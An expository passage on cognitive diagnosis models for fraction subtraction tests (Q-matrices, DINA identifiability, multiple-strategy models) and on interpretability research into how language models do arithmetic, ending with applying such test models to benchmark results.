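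These methods depend partly on the matrix they are supposed to check, because researchers use it to group people by their estimated skills. If many entries are wrong, the groups will be wrong too.

*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) applied both methods to an established expert matrix for 11 fraction subtraction items and four skills, using the answers of 536 people. Both methods flagged the same three of the matrix's 32 ones for removal, two for reducing and one for borrowing. This is probably because the experts had assigned skills by type of item, even where an item's numbers made a step unnecessary. The methods' results are suggestions for experts to review.

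### Profiles that predict the same answers

Even a correct Q-matrix may not allow researchers to tell all the profiles apart. In the four-item test, students who can't subtract are expected to get every item wrong, whether or not they can reduce or borrow. For a student with no right answers, the model's estimated probability of being able to borrow is 0.485, almost the same as the 0.5 assumed before the test. Testing more students or adding more items like these wouldn't help.

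A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different answers. DINA is identifiable only if its Q-matrix is complete, meaning that every skill has at least one item that requires only that skill. The four-item test has such an item only for subtraction. Adding "Simplify 6/8" and "Write 4 1/8 as 3 and how many eighths?" would make the matrix complete, but neither is a subtraction problem.

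Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability of the DINA Model*, proved that completeness isn't enough. The answers determine every slip probability, guessing probability and profile share only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

1. It is complete.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the matrix.

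Gu and Xu illustrate the third condition with a test of two skills. Two of its ten items require one skill each, and the other eight require both. They simulated the answers of 100,000 people and found two solutions with the same log-likelihood, −571,659.1708. The guessing probabilities for the first two items were 0.199 and 0.201 in one solution, close to the true 0.2, and 0.321 and 0.046 in the other. Without knowing the true values, a researcher could not tell from the answers which solution was more accurate, even with a sample this large.

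*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) points out that the conditions require a test of K skills to have at least K + log₂K + 1 items, with the logarithm rounded up. A test of three skills therefore needs at least six items, and a test of eight needs at least 12.

Real tests often fail to meet the conditions even when they have enough items. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) examines the Q-matrix for Tatsuoka's fraction subtraction data, which has 20 items and eight skills. Only three items require a single skill, so the matrix can't be complete. An English grammar test with 28 items and three skills does much better, with at least three single-skill items for each skill. In the 11-item fraction matrix, every item requires basic subtraction, so the eight of its 16 profiles that lack this skill all predict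 the same answers, with every item wrong.

### Can the answers determine the Q-matrix?

Some researchers estimate the Q-matrix from the answers. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) does this for Boost Reading, a digital learning program with no existing list of which skills each item requires. The procedure proposes new rows one at a time and rejects any that would leave an item without a skill or a skill with fewer than three items. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, so different skill profiles may still predict the same answers under a matrix that passes them.

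Lin and Xu show that the answers can determine a Q-matrix even if it is incomplete. One of their examples has four skills and six items, each requiring a different pair of skills. If there are no slips or guesses and every distinguishable group of profiles occurs, the only other four-skill matrices that predict the same answers are those that list the skills in a different order. The test still can't distinguish someone with one skill from someone with none, because both fail every item. If four suitable items are added, the result also holds for the DINA model, which allows slips and guesses.

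When three items each require a different pair of three skills, the answers no longer determine the matrix. Someone with exactly two of the skills gets one item right, someone with all three gets every item right, and everyone else gets none right. A test in which each item requires a different single skill would produce the same answers if nobody had exactly two of those skills. A student who gets only the first item right therefore has two skills according to one matrix and one according to the other.

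Lin and Xu generated 1,000 random matrices with 50 items and ten skills. None was complete, but all were identifiable when there were no slips or guesses. In real school subjects, some skills build on others, so the matrices aren't random. One of Lin and Xu's necessary conditions is that for any two skills, each has an item that requires it but not the other. The 11-item fraction matrix fails this condition because no item requires borrowing without basic subtraction.

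The four-item test fails it too. In a rival matrix, item 2 could require only reducing, item 3 only borrowing, and item 4 only reducing and borrowing. If everyone who can reduce or borrow can also subtract, this matrix predicts the same answers as the original. We know from understanding fractions, not from the students' answers, that solving 5/8 − 1/8 involves subtraction.

### Why good fit doesn't prove that the skills exist

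Fit can still rule out some bad matrices. Zhang, Jin and Xue had language models write alternatives to the expert matrix. One differed from it in nine of the 44 entries and fitted much worse under the DINA model, with a −2 ln L that was 347 points higher. Another, based on a language model's step-by-step solutions, differed in eight entries and fitted as well as the experts' under the same model (5,044.9 against 5,045.8). But when the researchers classified people with G-DINA, this second alternative gave 36% of them different skill profiles from the expert matrix. Fit alone would give a teacher no good reason to prefer either set of diagnoses.

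Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested alternatives to an expert matrix for a thermodynamics test. Tamboli and colleagues report that the best alternative fitted about 600 students' answers better than the experts' matrix did. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues still treat better fit as only one piece of evidence that a matrix describes how students think.

There may not be separate skills at all. Suppose people differ only in a single ability, and each person solves every item up to some level of difficulty. On three items ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a correct answer, the possible patterns are 000, 100, 110 and 111. A Q-matrix in which the first item requires skill A, the second A and B, and the third A, B and C predicts the same four patterns. A researcher could fit the DINA model perfectly and report that students learn three skills in a fixed order, although the students differ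 only in how much of the one ability they have. The students' written work would be better evidence. If the model classifies a student as able to borrow, the student's working for 3 1/5 − 1 3/5 should show 3 1/5 rewritten as 2 6/5.

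## What happens when one fraction problem can be solved by two methods?

A pupil can work out 4 1/3 − 1 2/3 in two ways. One is to convert both mixed numbers into improper fractions, which gives 13/3 − 5/3 = 8/3, or 2 2/3. The other is to subtract the whole numbers and fractions separately. Because 2/3 is larger than 1/3, the pupil first borrows one from the 4 and rewrites 4 1/3 as 3 4/3. Then 3 − 1 = 2 and 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, so the answer is again 2 2/3.

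Mislevy (1994), in *Test Theory Reconceived*, reports that the middle school pupils in Tatsuoka's research typically used one of these two methods. He lists seven skills that the methods draw on. Based on how he coded a similar problem on Tatsuoka's test, 4 1/3 − 1 5/3, six of them apply here.

| Skill | Converting | Separating |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract fractions | 13/3 − 5/3 | 4/3 − 2/3 |
| Simplify the answer | 8/3 = 2 2/3 | not needed |
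| Convert a mixed number to a fraction | 4 1/3 = 13/3 | not needed |
| Borrow between columns | 13 − 5 | not needed |
| Separate whole numbers from fractions | not needed | 4 and 1/3, 1 and 2/3 |
| Borrow one from the whole number | not needed | 4 1/3 = 3 4/3 |

The seventh skill, converting a whole number to a fraction, matters for problems like 2 − 1/3.

### The most reused answers in the field

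The usual version of Tatsuoka's data contains 536 pupils' right and wrong answers to 20 subtraction problems. Researchers often analyse only part of it, such as the 11 items in the previous section. Mislevy used 530 pupils and 15 items. De la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, also used 15 items but report 2,144 pupils, exactly four times 536, and don't explain the difference. If their file contained every pupil four times, their margins of error would be half as large as they should be.

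The data are popular partly because they are easy to get. The software help page *fraction.subtraction.data* lists the Royal Statistical Society's website as their source, and Close (2012) got real answers from the same website to analyse alongside simulated ones. Researchers can also compare a new model with older ones on the same answers, and the steps in fraction subtraction are fairly easy to list. The drawback is that much of the evidence about these models comes from a few hundred pupils and 20 problems.

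### Success by either method

The ordinary DINA model expects success only from pupils who have every skill in an item's row of the Q-matrix. De la Torre and Douglas extended it by writing one Q-matrix for each method. In their multiple-strategy DINA model, pupils should get an item right, unless they slip, if they have all the skills for at least one method:

P(correct) = 1 − s if the pupil's skills are complete for any method

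P(correct) = g otherwise

A pupil might be able to convert, simplify and subtract, including borrowing between columns, but not borrow one from a whole number. If the slip probability s is 0.1 and the guessing probability g is 0.2, a model that includes only the separating method gives this pupil a 0.2 chance of solving 4 1/3 − 1 2/3, because separating requires that borrowing. The two-method model gives 0.9, because the pupil can convert instead.

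| The pupil has all the skills for | Separating only in the model | Both methods in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Separating | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Converting | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both methods | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A right answer is also weaker evidence that a pupil has the skills for separating when the model includes the second method, because the pupil may have converted instead. If the four kinds of pupil are equally common, the probability that a pupil who answers correctly has those skills is 82% under the one-method model and 62% under the two-method model.

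The model doesn't estimate which method a pupil used. It allows pupils to change method from item to item, but it assumes that they always find a method they can carry out and that slips and guesses are equally likely with either method. De la Torre and Douglas acknowledge both assumptions, and note that the model would need separate slip and guessing probabilities for each method to represent Siegler's finding that children make more errors with some strategies than with others.

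A second method can also make skills harder to tell apart. In one of their examples, a six-item test covers five skills, which allow 32 possible skill profiles. With two methods, the test separates these profiles into only 16 groups, even if nobody slips or guesses. Rearranging which skills each item requires under the second method raises the number to 23. The test is the same length and neither method is simpler, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of items.

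They also simulated pupils who could use either method and fitted the one-method model to their answers. Many of the estimated guessing probabilities were too high, because correct answers reached by the other method counted as guesses. When they fitted the two-method model to answers from pupils who had only one method, a few slip probabilities were too high instead. The model had classified pupils as having skills they lacked, so their wrong answers counted as slips.

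### Does the second method improve the fit?

On Tatsuoka's items, the second method made almost no difference to how well the model fitted.

| | One method (separating) | Two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 36 | 38 |
| −2 ln L | 41,597.2 | 41,597.3 |
| AIC | 41,669.2 | 41,673.3 |
| BIC | 41,873.4 | 41,888.8 |

De la Torre and Douglas report AIC and BIC, and the −2 ln L in the table is their AIC minus its penalty. They describe the BIC difference of 15.4 as strong evidence for the one-method model, but practically all of it is the penalty for the two-method model's two extra parameters, which describe how common the two additional skills are. Both models fit the answers equally well. Counting 536 pupils instead of 2,144 would reduce the penalty to 12.6, but it would still account for practically all of the difference.

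They suggest that one method may have been dominant, or that assuming equal slips and guesses for both methods was too restrictive. Few pupils may also have had the combination of skills needed to tell the models apart. On 4 1/3 − 1 5/3, the models' predictions differ only for pupils who have the skills for converting but not for separating. The two-method model's estimates imply that only about 6% of pupils could convert a mixed number but not borrow. Most of the others had both skills or neither, and the two models make nearly the same predictions for them, whichever method they used.

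The estimates for the items were similar too. Only one guessing probability changed by more than 0.01, falling from 0.17 to 0.06 for 2 − 1/3. The one-method Q-matrix requires borrowing for this problem, but some of the apparent guessers may have written it as 6/3 − 1/3, which doesn't need borrowing. De la Torre and Douglas offer another explanation, that their matrix lists an unnecessary skill for this item. Removing that skill might lower the estimate without adding a second method.

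Neither model fit 3/4 − 3/8 well. It is the only one of the 15 problems that needs a common denominator, and finding one isn't among the seven skills. Under both models, anyone who could subtract fractions should therefore have got it right, so wrong answers from those students counted as slips, which pushed the slip probability up to 0.28.

The models fit equally well but lead to somewhat different diagnoses. The one-method model's estimates imply that about 48% of the pupils could borrow, compared with 42% for the two-method model.

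### How does a pupil choose a method?

Mislevy's model, published as a journal article in 1996, does try to infer which method each pupil uses. Like most mixture models, it assumes that a pupil uses one method for the whole test. Each pupil also either has or lacks each of the seven skills, and the chance of a right answer depends on whether the pupil has the skills the item requires under that method. The model therefore predicts that a pupil who cannot borrow, and who could convert but always separates, will fail a borrowing item, whereas the two-method DINA model predicts success.

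The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each new answer updates the probabilities of the other variables. Mislevy first built one for pupils known to use the separating method. Before any answers were entered, the network put a pupil's chance of being able to simplify at 62% and of being able to borrow at 41%. He then entered mostly right answers to the items that didn't need simplifying and mostly wrong answers to those that did. The chance of being able to simplify fell to 6%, and the chance of being able to borrow rose to 70%.

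He joined this network to a similar one for converting so that he could also infer which method a pupil used. The evidence comes from problems that are easier with one method than the other. Separating makes 7 2/3 − 5 1/3 easy, since 7 − 5 = 2 and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, but a pupil who converts has to work out 23/3 − 16/3. On 2 1/3 − 1 2/3, separating requires borrowing, while converting gives the simple 7/3 − 5/3.

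Suppose half the pupils use each method. Half of those who separate can't borrow from a whole number, half of those who convert can't borrow between columns, and everyone has the other skills. With the same slip and guessing probabilities as before, the two problems give these results.

| 7 2/3 − 5 1/3 | 2 1/3 − 1 2/3 | Probability that the pupil separates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0.88 |
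| Wrong | Right | 0.12 |
| Right | Right | 0.50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 |

Two right answers don't change the probability that a pupil is using one method rather than the other, and neither do two wrong ones. Mislevy describes the same result for the full test, where mostly right or mostly wrong answers reveal a lot about a pupil's skills but almost nothing about their method. Right and wrong answers can reveal the method only if the pupil is good at some steps and bad at others.

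His probabilities for the separating network also depend on how Tatsuoka's rule-space analysis classified pupils. He took the approximate values from its results for pupils it had classified as separating. If it had misclassified many of them, the network's probabilities would reflect that error.

Mislevy regards a fixed method as a simplification, since adults often look at a problem before deciding which method would be easier. Ma and Guo (2019), in *Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies*, build this kind of choice into their model. On each item, the probability of using a method depends on how likely it is to work for that pupil:

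P(method m) = P(correct | m)^k / Σ_n P(correct | n)^k

Σ adds up the terms for all the available methods. With k = 1, called probability matching, a pupil chooses each method in proportion to its chance of success. A pupil with a 0.9 chance of success by converting and 0.2 by separating will convert 82% of the time and have an overall chance of 0.77. With k = 2, the same pupil will convert 95% of the time and have an overall chance of 0.87. As k grows, the pupil gets closer to always choosing the better method, as in the model of de la Torre and Douglas, and the overall chance approaches 0.9. Ma and Guo's model also allows rules other than DINA's, so having some of a method's skills can be better than having none.

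*GMSCDM*, Ma's help page for software that fits this model, lists the probability of each method for each item and skill profile among the results. But this probability follows from the formula, which gives a pupil with a 0.9 chance of success by either method a 50% probability of converting, whatever the value of k, even if the pupil has never converted a mixed number.

Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, propose a mixture model in which one method can be harder than another. The dissertation *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth* separates choosing a method from carrying out its steps, and tracks how methods change over time. Separating choice from execution is useful to a teacher,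 because a pupil who picks an awkward method needs different help from one who can't borrow.

### Credit for skills without a single right answer

In 2011, the psychometrician Lawrence DeCarlo found a more basic problem. In the fraction data, the DINA model often classified pupils who got every item wrong as having most of the skills.

This happens because some skills are tested only alongside another. According to documentation on Quantargo, a data science website, DeCarlo used a Q-matrix with eight skills that de la Torre and Douglas had used in 2004. Nineteen of its 20 items require subtracting numerators, and six of the other skills never appear without it. So, as in the four-item test of the previous section, the wrong answers of a pupil who can't subtract numerators give no information about those six skills.

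The model then bases its estimate on how common each skill is. If 70% of pupils can borrow, and this is unrelated to whether they can subtract, the model will give a pupil with no right answers close to a 70% probability of being able to borrow. A 50% cutoff for mastery would then classify that pupil as able to borrow.

One repair is to add test items that require one of the other skills but not subtraction. Another is to assume that the skills depend on a general ability, as de la Torre and Douglas did. Their one-method estimates imply that about 76% of all pupils could simplify, but only about 18% of those who couldn't subtract fractions. The assumption gives a more believable diagnosis of a pupil who got nothing right, but that diagnosis still comes from what other pupils could do. A poorly designed Q-matrix can also reduce accuracy in this kind of model.

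If some Q-matrix entries are in doubt, researchers can let the model estimate them, as DeCarlo later proposed. That can correct a wrong entry, but it can't help when the entries are right and the skills occur only together. It would then be more honest to report that the test can't determine whether the pupil has the skill.

Allowing two methods creates the same problem among the best pupils. A pupil who can convert, and has the other skills that converting requires, should get all 15 items right whether or not they can borrow from a whole number. If the model classifies this pupil as someone who can borrow, it does so because most able pupils can.

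### What the working would show

Right and wrong answers can show that a pupil succeeds on problems suited to one method and fails on problems suited to the other, but not how the pupil solved any particular problem.

Even without the working, a researcher could learn more by recording what pupils answered. Suppose three pupils get 4 1/3 − 1 2/3 wrong:

- One takes the smaller fraction from the larger and answers 3 1/3.
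- One follows the faulty rule that Tatsuoka described, adding 10 to the numerator after borrowing. This turns 4 1/3 into 3 11/3 and gives 2 9/3, or 5.
- One converts correctly but takes 13 − 5 to be 7, and answers 7/3.

All three would score 0 in the fraction data, although the first two answers point to separating and the third to converting.

Researchers could also identify the method behind a right answer from a pupil's written working. A pupil who writes 13/3 − 5/3 has converted, and one who writes 3 4/3 − 1 2/3 has separated and borrowed. If enough pupils showed their working, researchers could check the method Mislevy's model inferred for each pupil. They could also see whether pupils choose between methods the way Ma and Guo assume.

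Some researchers have collected evidence of this kind. Mislevy and Anne Béland used students' explanations of their strategies to model how they solved balance-beam problems. In Hickendorff and colleagues' (2008) study of Dutch pupils, *Solution Strategies and Achievement in Dutch Complex Arithmetic*, people coded the pupils' strategies directly instead of inferring them from the pattern of right answers.

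Coding takes time, and it works only if pupils write down their steps. A pupil who solves 4 1/3 − 1 2/3 mentally may write only the answer, 2 2/3. Mislevy suggests also using response times or asking pupils how they solved the problem, and expects that a model in which pupils switch methods would need such information.

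## Do language models use several mechanisms for one task?

Psychologists have to infer a child's strategy from answers, response times or spoken reports, but researchers can directly examine a language model's mechanism, the internal computation that produces its answer. A language model is a neural network, like McClelland's model of the balance scale, but it learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a short number) in a text.

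Arithmetic is a convenient test case because many models treat any number up to a few hundred as one token, so they must produce the whole answer to 226 − 68 in one step.

These models process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and neurons then transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to give it as the answer.

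### How researchers find a mechanism

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a standard method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and store the activity of every component.
2. Run it on another problem, such as 226 − 68, but replace the activity of one component with its stored activity.
3. Measure how much the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

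A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose as the mechanism, usually the ones with the largest effects. To test it, they disable everything else, often by fixing each component at its average activity over many problems. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means that every component is disabled. If the values are 1 for the full model, 0.5 for nothing and 0.98 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.96. The circuit may still get fewer than 96% of problems right. If the right answer has a logit of 24.5 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 25, the ratio is 0.98, but the model will probably give the wrong answer.

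Researchers usually average the effects of patching over many problems. If a model used one mechanism for half of them and another for the rest, the circuit found this way could contain parts of both, much as Siegler's average response times combined several strategies. To separate the mechanisms, researchers would have to group the problems by the circuit each one uses.

### Two ways to add on a clock

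The clearest evidence that networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task comes from networks much smaller than language models. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

"The Clock and the Pizza" describes two algorithms for modular addition that both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between them and uses its direction from the centre to work out the sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 2.

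The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. On a single circle, the Clock algorithm supports every right answer equally strongly. The Pizza algorithm's support depends on how far apart the numbers are:

support for the right answer = |cos(half the angle between the numbers)|

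On a 12-hour clock, this value is 1 for two equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers three hours apart and 0 for numbers six hours apart. Different problems are therefore hard for the two algorithms. Mislevy and Verhelst require this difference to infer a strategy from right and wrong answers.

But the Pizza network used several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so numbers that were opposite on one circle could be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the problems right, compared with 91.4% with three. The extra circles prevent most of the errors that would reveal the algorithm. The researchers could still identify it from the logits. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the logits' variance and the Clock formula explained 75%.

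A network with working attention heads learned the Clock algorithm, which involves multiplying the inputs, while a network with fixed attention learned the Pizza algorithm from the same data. Small changes in a network's settings or starting values could also change which algorithm it learned.

Whether these count as two mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network follow the same more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as about every fourth one, and the answer is the number the groups agree on. Holistic and piecemeal rotation could likewise be counted as one strategy or two, since both are forms of rotation.

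### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths). Their main results are for the 8-billion version of Llama 3. Its arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness.

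Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". A few rough rules together can single out one number. For example, only 158 lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

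The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. But they wrote the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped the expected one by more than 60%.

Disabling neurons gave more direct evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

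Problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training. The heuristics developed gradually, and disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested. They found no sign that the model had first used another mechanism, the way children count before they can recall answers. But the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so an earlier mechanism might have disappeared by then.

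### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly mechanism. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent each number as a position on a kind of helix. The helix combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle of 10, for example, gives its last digit.

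In their account, the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. GPT-J's attention heads copy the helix positions of both numbers to the end of the problem. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the position of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that position into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its internal activity for the first number with activity from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Activity calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13.

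They then disabled all but about 1% of the neurons, and GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the remaining neurons' activity with values from a helix-based formula, the model performed about 75% as well as it had with the real activity.

The addition step is the least certain part. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how GPT-J turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, and a collection of heuristics might also produce the right position. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is therefore weaker than the evidence for the helix. The sum's helix also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock algorithm could be "one method of an ensemble".

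### One digit at a time

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. They selected neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position, and swapped the activity of those neurons between two problems. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the model has an independent units circuit, copying that circuit's activity from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 573.

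In Llama 3 8B, the swaps changed the answer exactly as predicted in 51% of addition problems for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Across three models and both addition and subtraction, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 68.5%. These rates are for the best of several cut-offs for selecting neurons. The swaps weren't perfectly selective. For the units, the probability of the predicted answer rose by 31 percentage points, but the probability of an answer that also took its tens digit from the second problem rose by 11 points.

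The circuits were also large. For addition in Llama 3 8B, they contained an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer, compared with 1.5% in Nikankin and colleagues' study. The two studies selected neurons differently, which probably explains much of the gap, since a neuron's activity can depend on the units digit without much affecting the answer.

### Rival accounts, or parts of one mechanism?

The three accounts may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that activates for even answers implements a heuristic, but it could also be reading the helix's circle of 2 or belong to the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. In what they describe as a preliminary analysis, they examined the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found that the heuristics usually matched the circuit. For example, a neuron for answers from 900 to 999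 was in the hundreds circuit.

The accounts differ more clearly on carrying. The helix's circle of 100 represents the last two digits together, so moving 15 steps from 47 gives 62, with the carry included. Independent digit circuits need some other way to carry. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units circuit from 347 + 415, which requires a carry, into 347 + 231, which equals 578 and doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units digit usually changed without adding the carry to the tens digit. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carrying.

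A model could use both a helix and digit circuits, but these experiments don't settle whether one does. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition with numbers below 100, while Baeumel and colleagues used three-digit numbers, and GPT-J, at least, seems to represent those differently from smaller numbers.

The errors don't show which account is right either. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the model also raising the logits of numbers 10 above and below the right answer. But the same errors could occur if one circuit computed the units digit correctly and another got the tens digit wrong. A failure to carry is a less likely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the problem required a carry.

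### The same problem in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B 2,520 multiplication problems in three formats. It solved 75% of them when they were written as symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems.

They identified the neurons that mattered most in each format, using only problems the model had solved, and kept those that mattered in all three. From layer 16 onwards, 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full faithfulness on addition and subtraction, with the attention heads and earlier layers left intact. Disabling the shared neurons did much more damage than disabling random ones.

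The researchers then took problems that the model solved as code or words but failed as symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

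The transfer may have just copied the finished answer, though. By layer 19, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's activity more than half of the time, and the transfer included that layer and later ones. The result is good evidence that different formats share the neurons that deliver the answer, but the model could still reach that answer in different ways for different formats. The shared neurons also didn't always do the same job, since on average only 31% of them matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats.

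de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared digits with number words in 13 models, which had from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and format, they took the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects as the circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one.

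| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. That is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but most of the neurons are not shared. Naganna and colleagues may have found more sharing because they studied only solved problems and late layers.

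With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Spanish runs from about 0.04 to 0.86. More capable models might also have both greater overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other. But general capability can't explain differences between problems within a single model. In 12 of the 13 models, the digit circuit contributed significantly more to English problems that the model got right than to those it got wrong. When it contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, but a large contribution didn't guarantee a right answer. De Varda and colleagues note that finding shared neurons doesn't show which algorithm they carry out.

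### What varies, and when?

Mechanisms can differ between networks, as strategies differ between people. For example, the modular-addition networks learned different algorithms from the same training data. Language models' mechanisms can also differ because the models read and write numbers differently. Gemma 2 9B produces one digit at a time, so when it starts a three-digit answer it needs only the hundreds digit and possibly a carry. Baeumel and colleagues found no circuit for the units digit in it at that point.

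Mechanisms also vary between items. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation. There is weaker evidence that problem size matters. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found that in GPT-NeoX-20B, the right answer became the leading candidate around layers 32 to 34 for small sums, but only in the last layer, 44, for large ones. They suggest this could indicate different mechanisms, but a single mechanism might need more layers for large sums.

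Apart from rounding errors, a language model calculates the same logits every time it receives the same text. Chance enters only when software picks a token from the resulting probabilities. If the answer is a single token, it can differ between attempts, but the same mechanism produces it each time. If the model writes out its reasoning, an early random choice can change everything that follows.

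Language models can also use several mechanisms at once in a single attempt, as they do with the circles and heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, see this "parallel exploitation of heterogeneous mechanisms" as a difference from human cognition. Siegler's simulation of children, for example, runs one strategy at a time. If a model combines the same mechanisms on every problem, its right and wrong answers could look like those of a test-taker with a single strategy.

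### Do frontier models work the same way?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues describe one study of a commercial model, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. They found two pathways for addition, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that works out the units digit. This resembles the combination of rough and exact information in the smaller models, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is no longer close to the most capable models.

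Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, even within one model family. Nikankin and colleagues reported similar heuristics in both sizes of Llama 3, but swapping digit circuits changed the answer as predicted in 19.5% to 68.5% of problems in the smaller model and only 7.5% to 33.5% in the 70-billion-parameter model. These experiments also made the models answer immediately, while current frontier models can write out intermediate steps or use a calculator. A frontier model might still use heuristics or a helix for each small sum, but its overall method would depend on the steps it wrote.

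## What can these test models learn from language models' right and wrong answers?

Researchers can't examine the internal activity of most commercial language models, but they can give them tests. Developers routinely run their models on benchmarks, sets of hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. A record of which models got which questions right has the same form as the results of a human exam, so a researcher could in principle fit any of the psychologists' test models to it.

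### What counts as a test-taker?

In human data, each row usually holds one person's answers. With language models, the researcher has to decide what each row holds, and the decision changes what a latent class would mean.

| Each row is | What a class might be |
|---|---|
| A model | Models that find different questions hard |
| A checkpoint (a saved version of a model's parameters) | A stage of training, or the effect of some further training |
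| A model with one way of writing the prompt | Prompts that change which questions are hard |
| One sampled set of answers | Variation between a single model's attempts |

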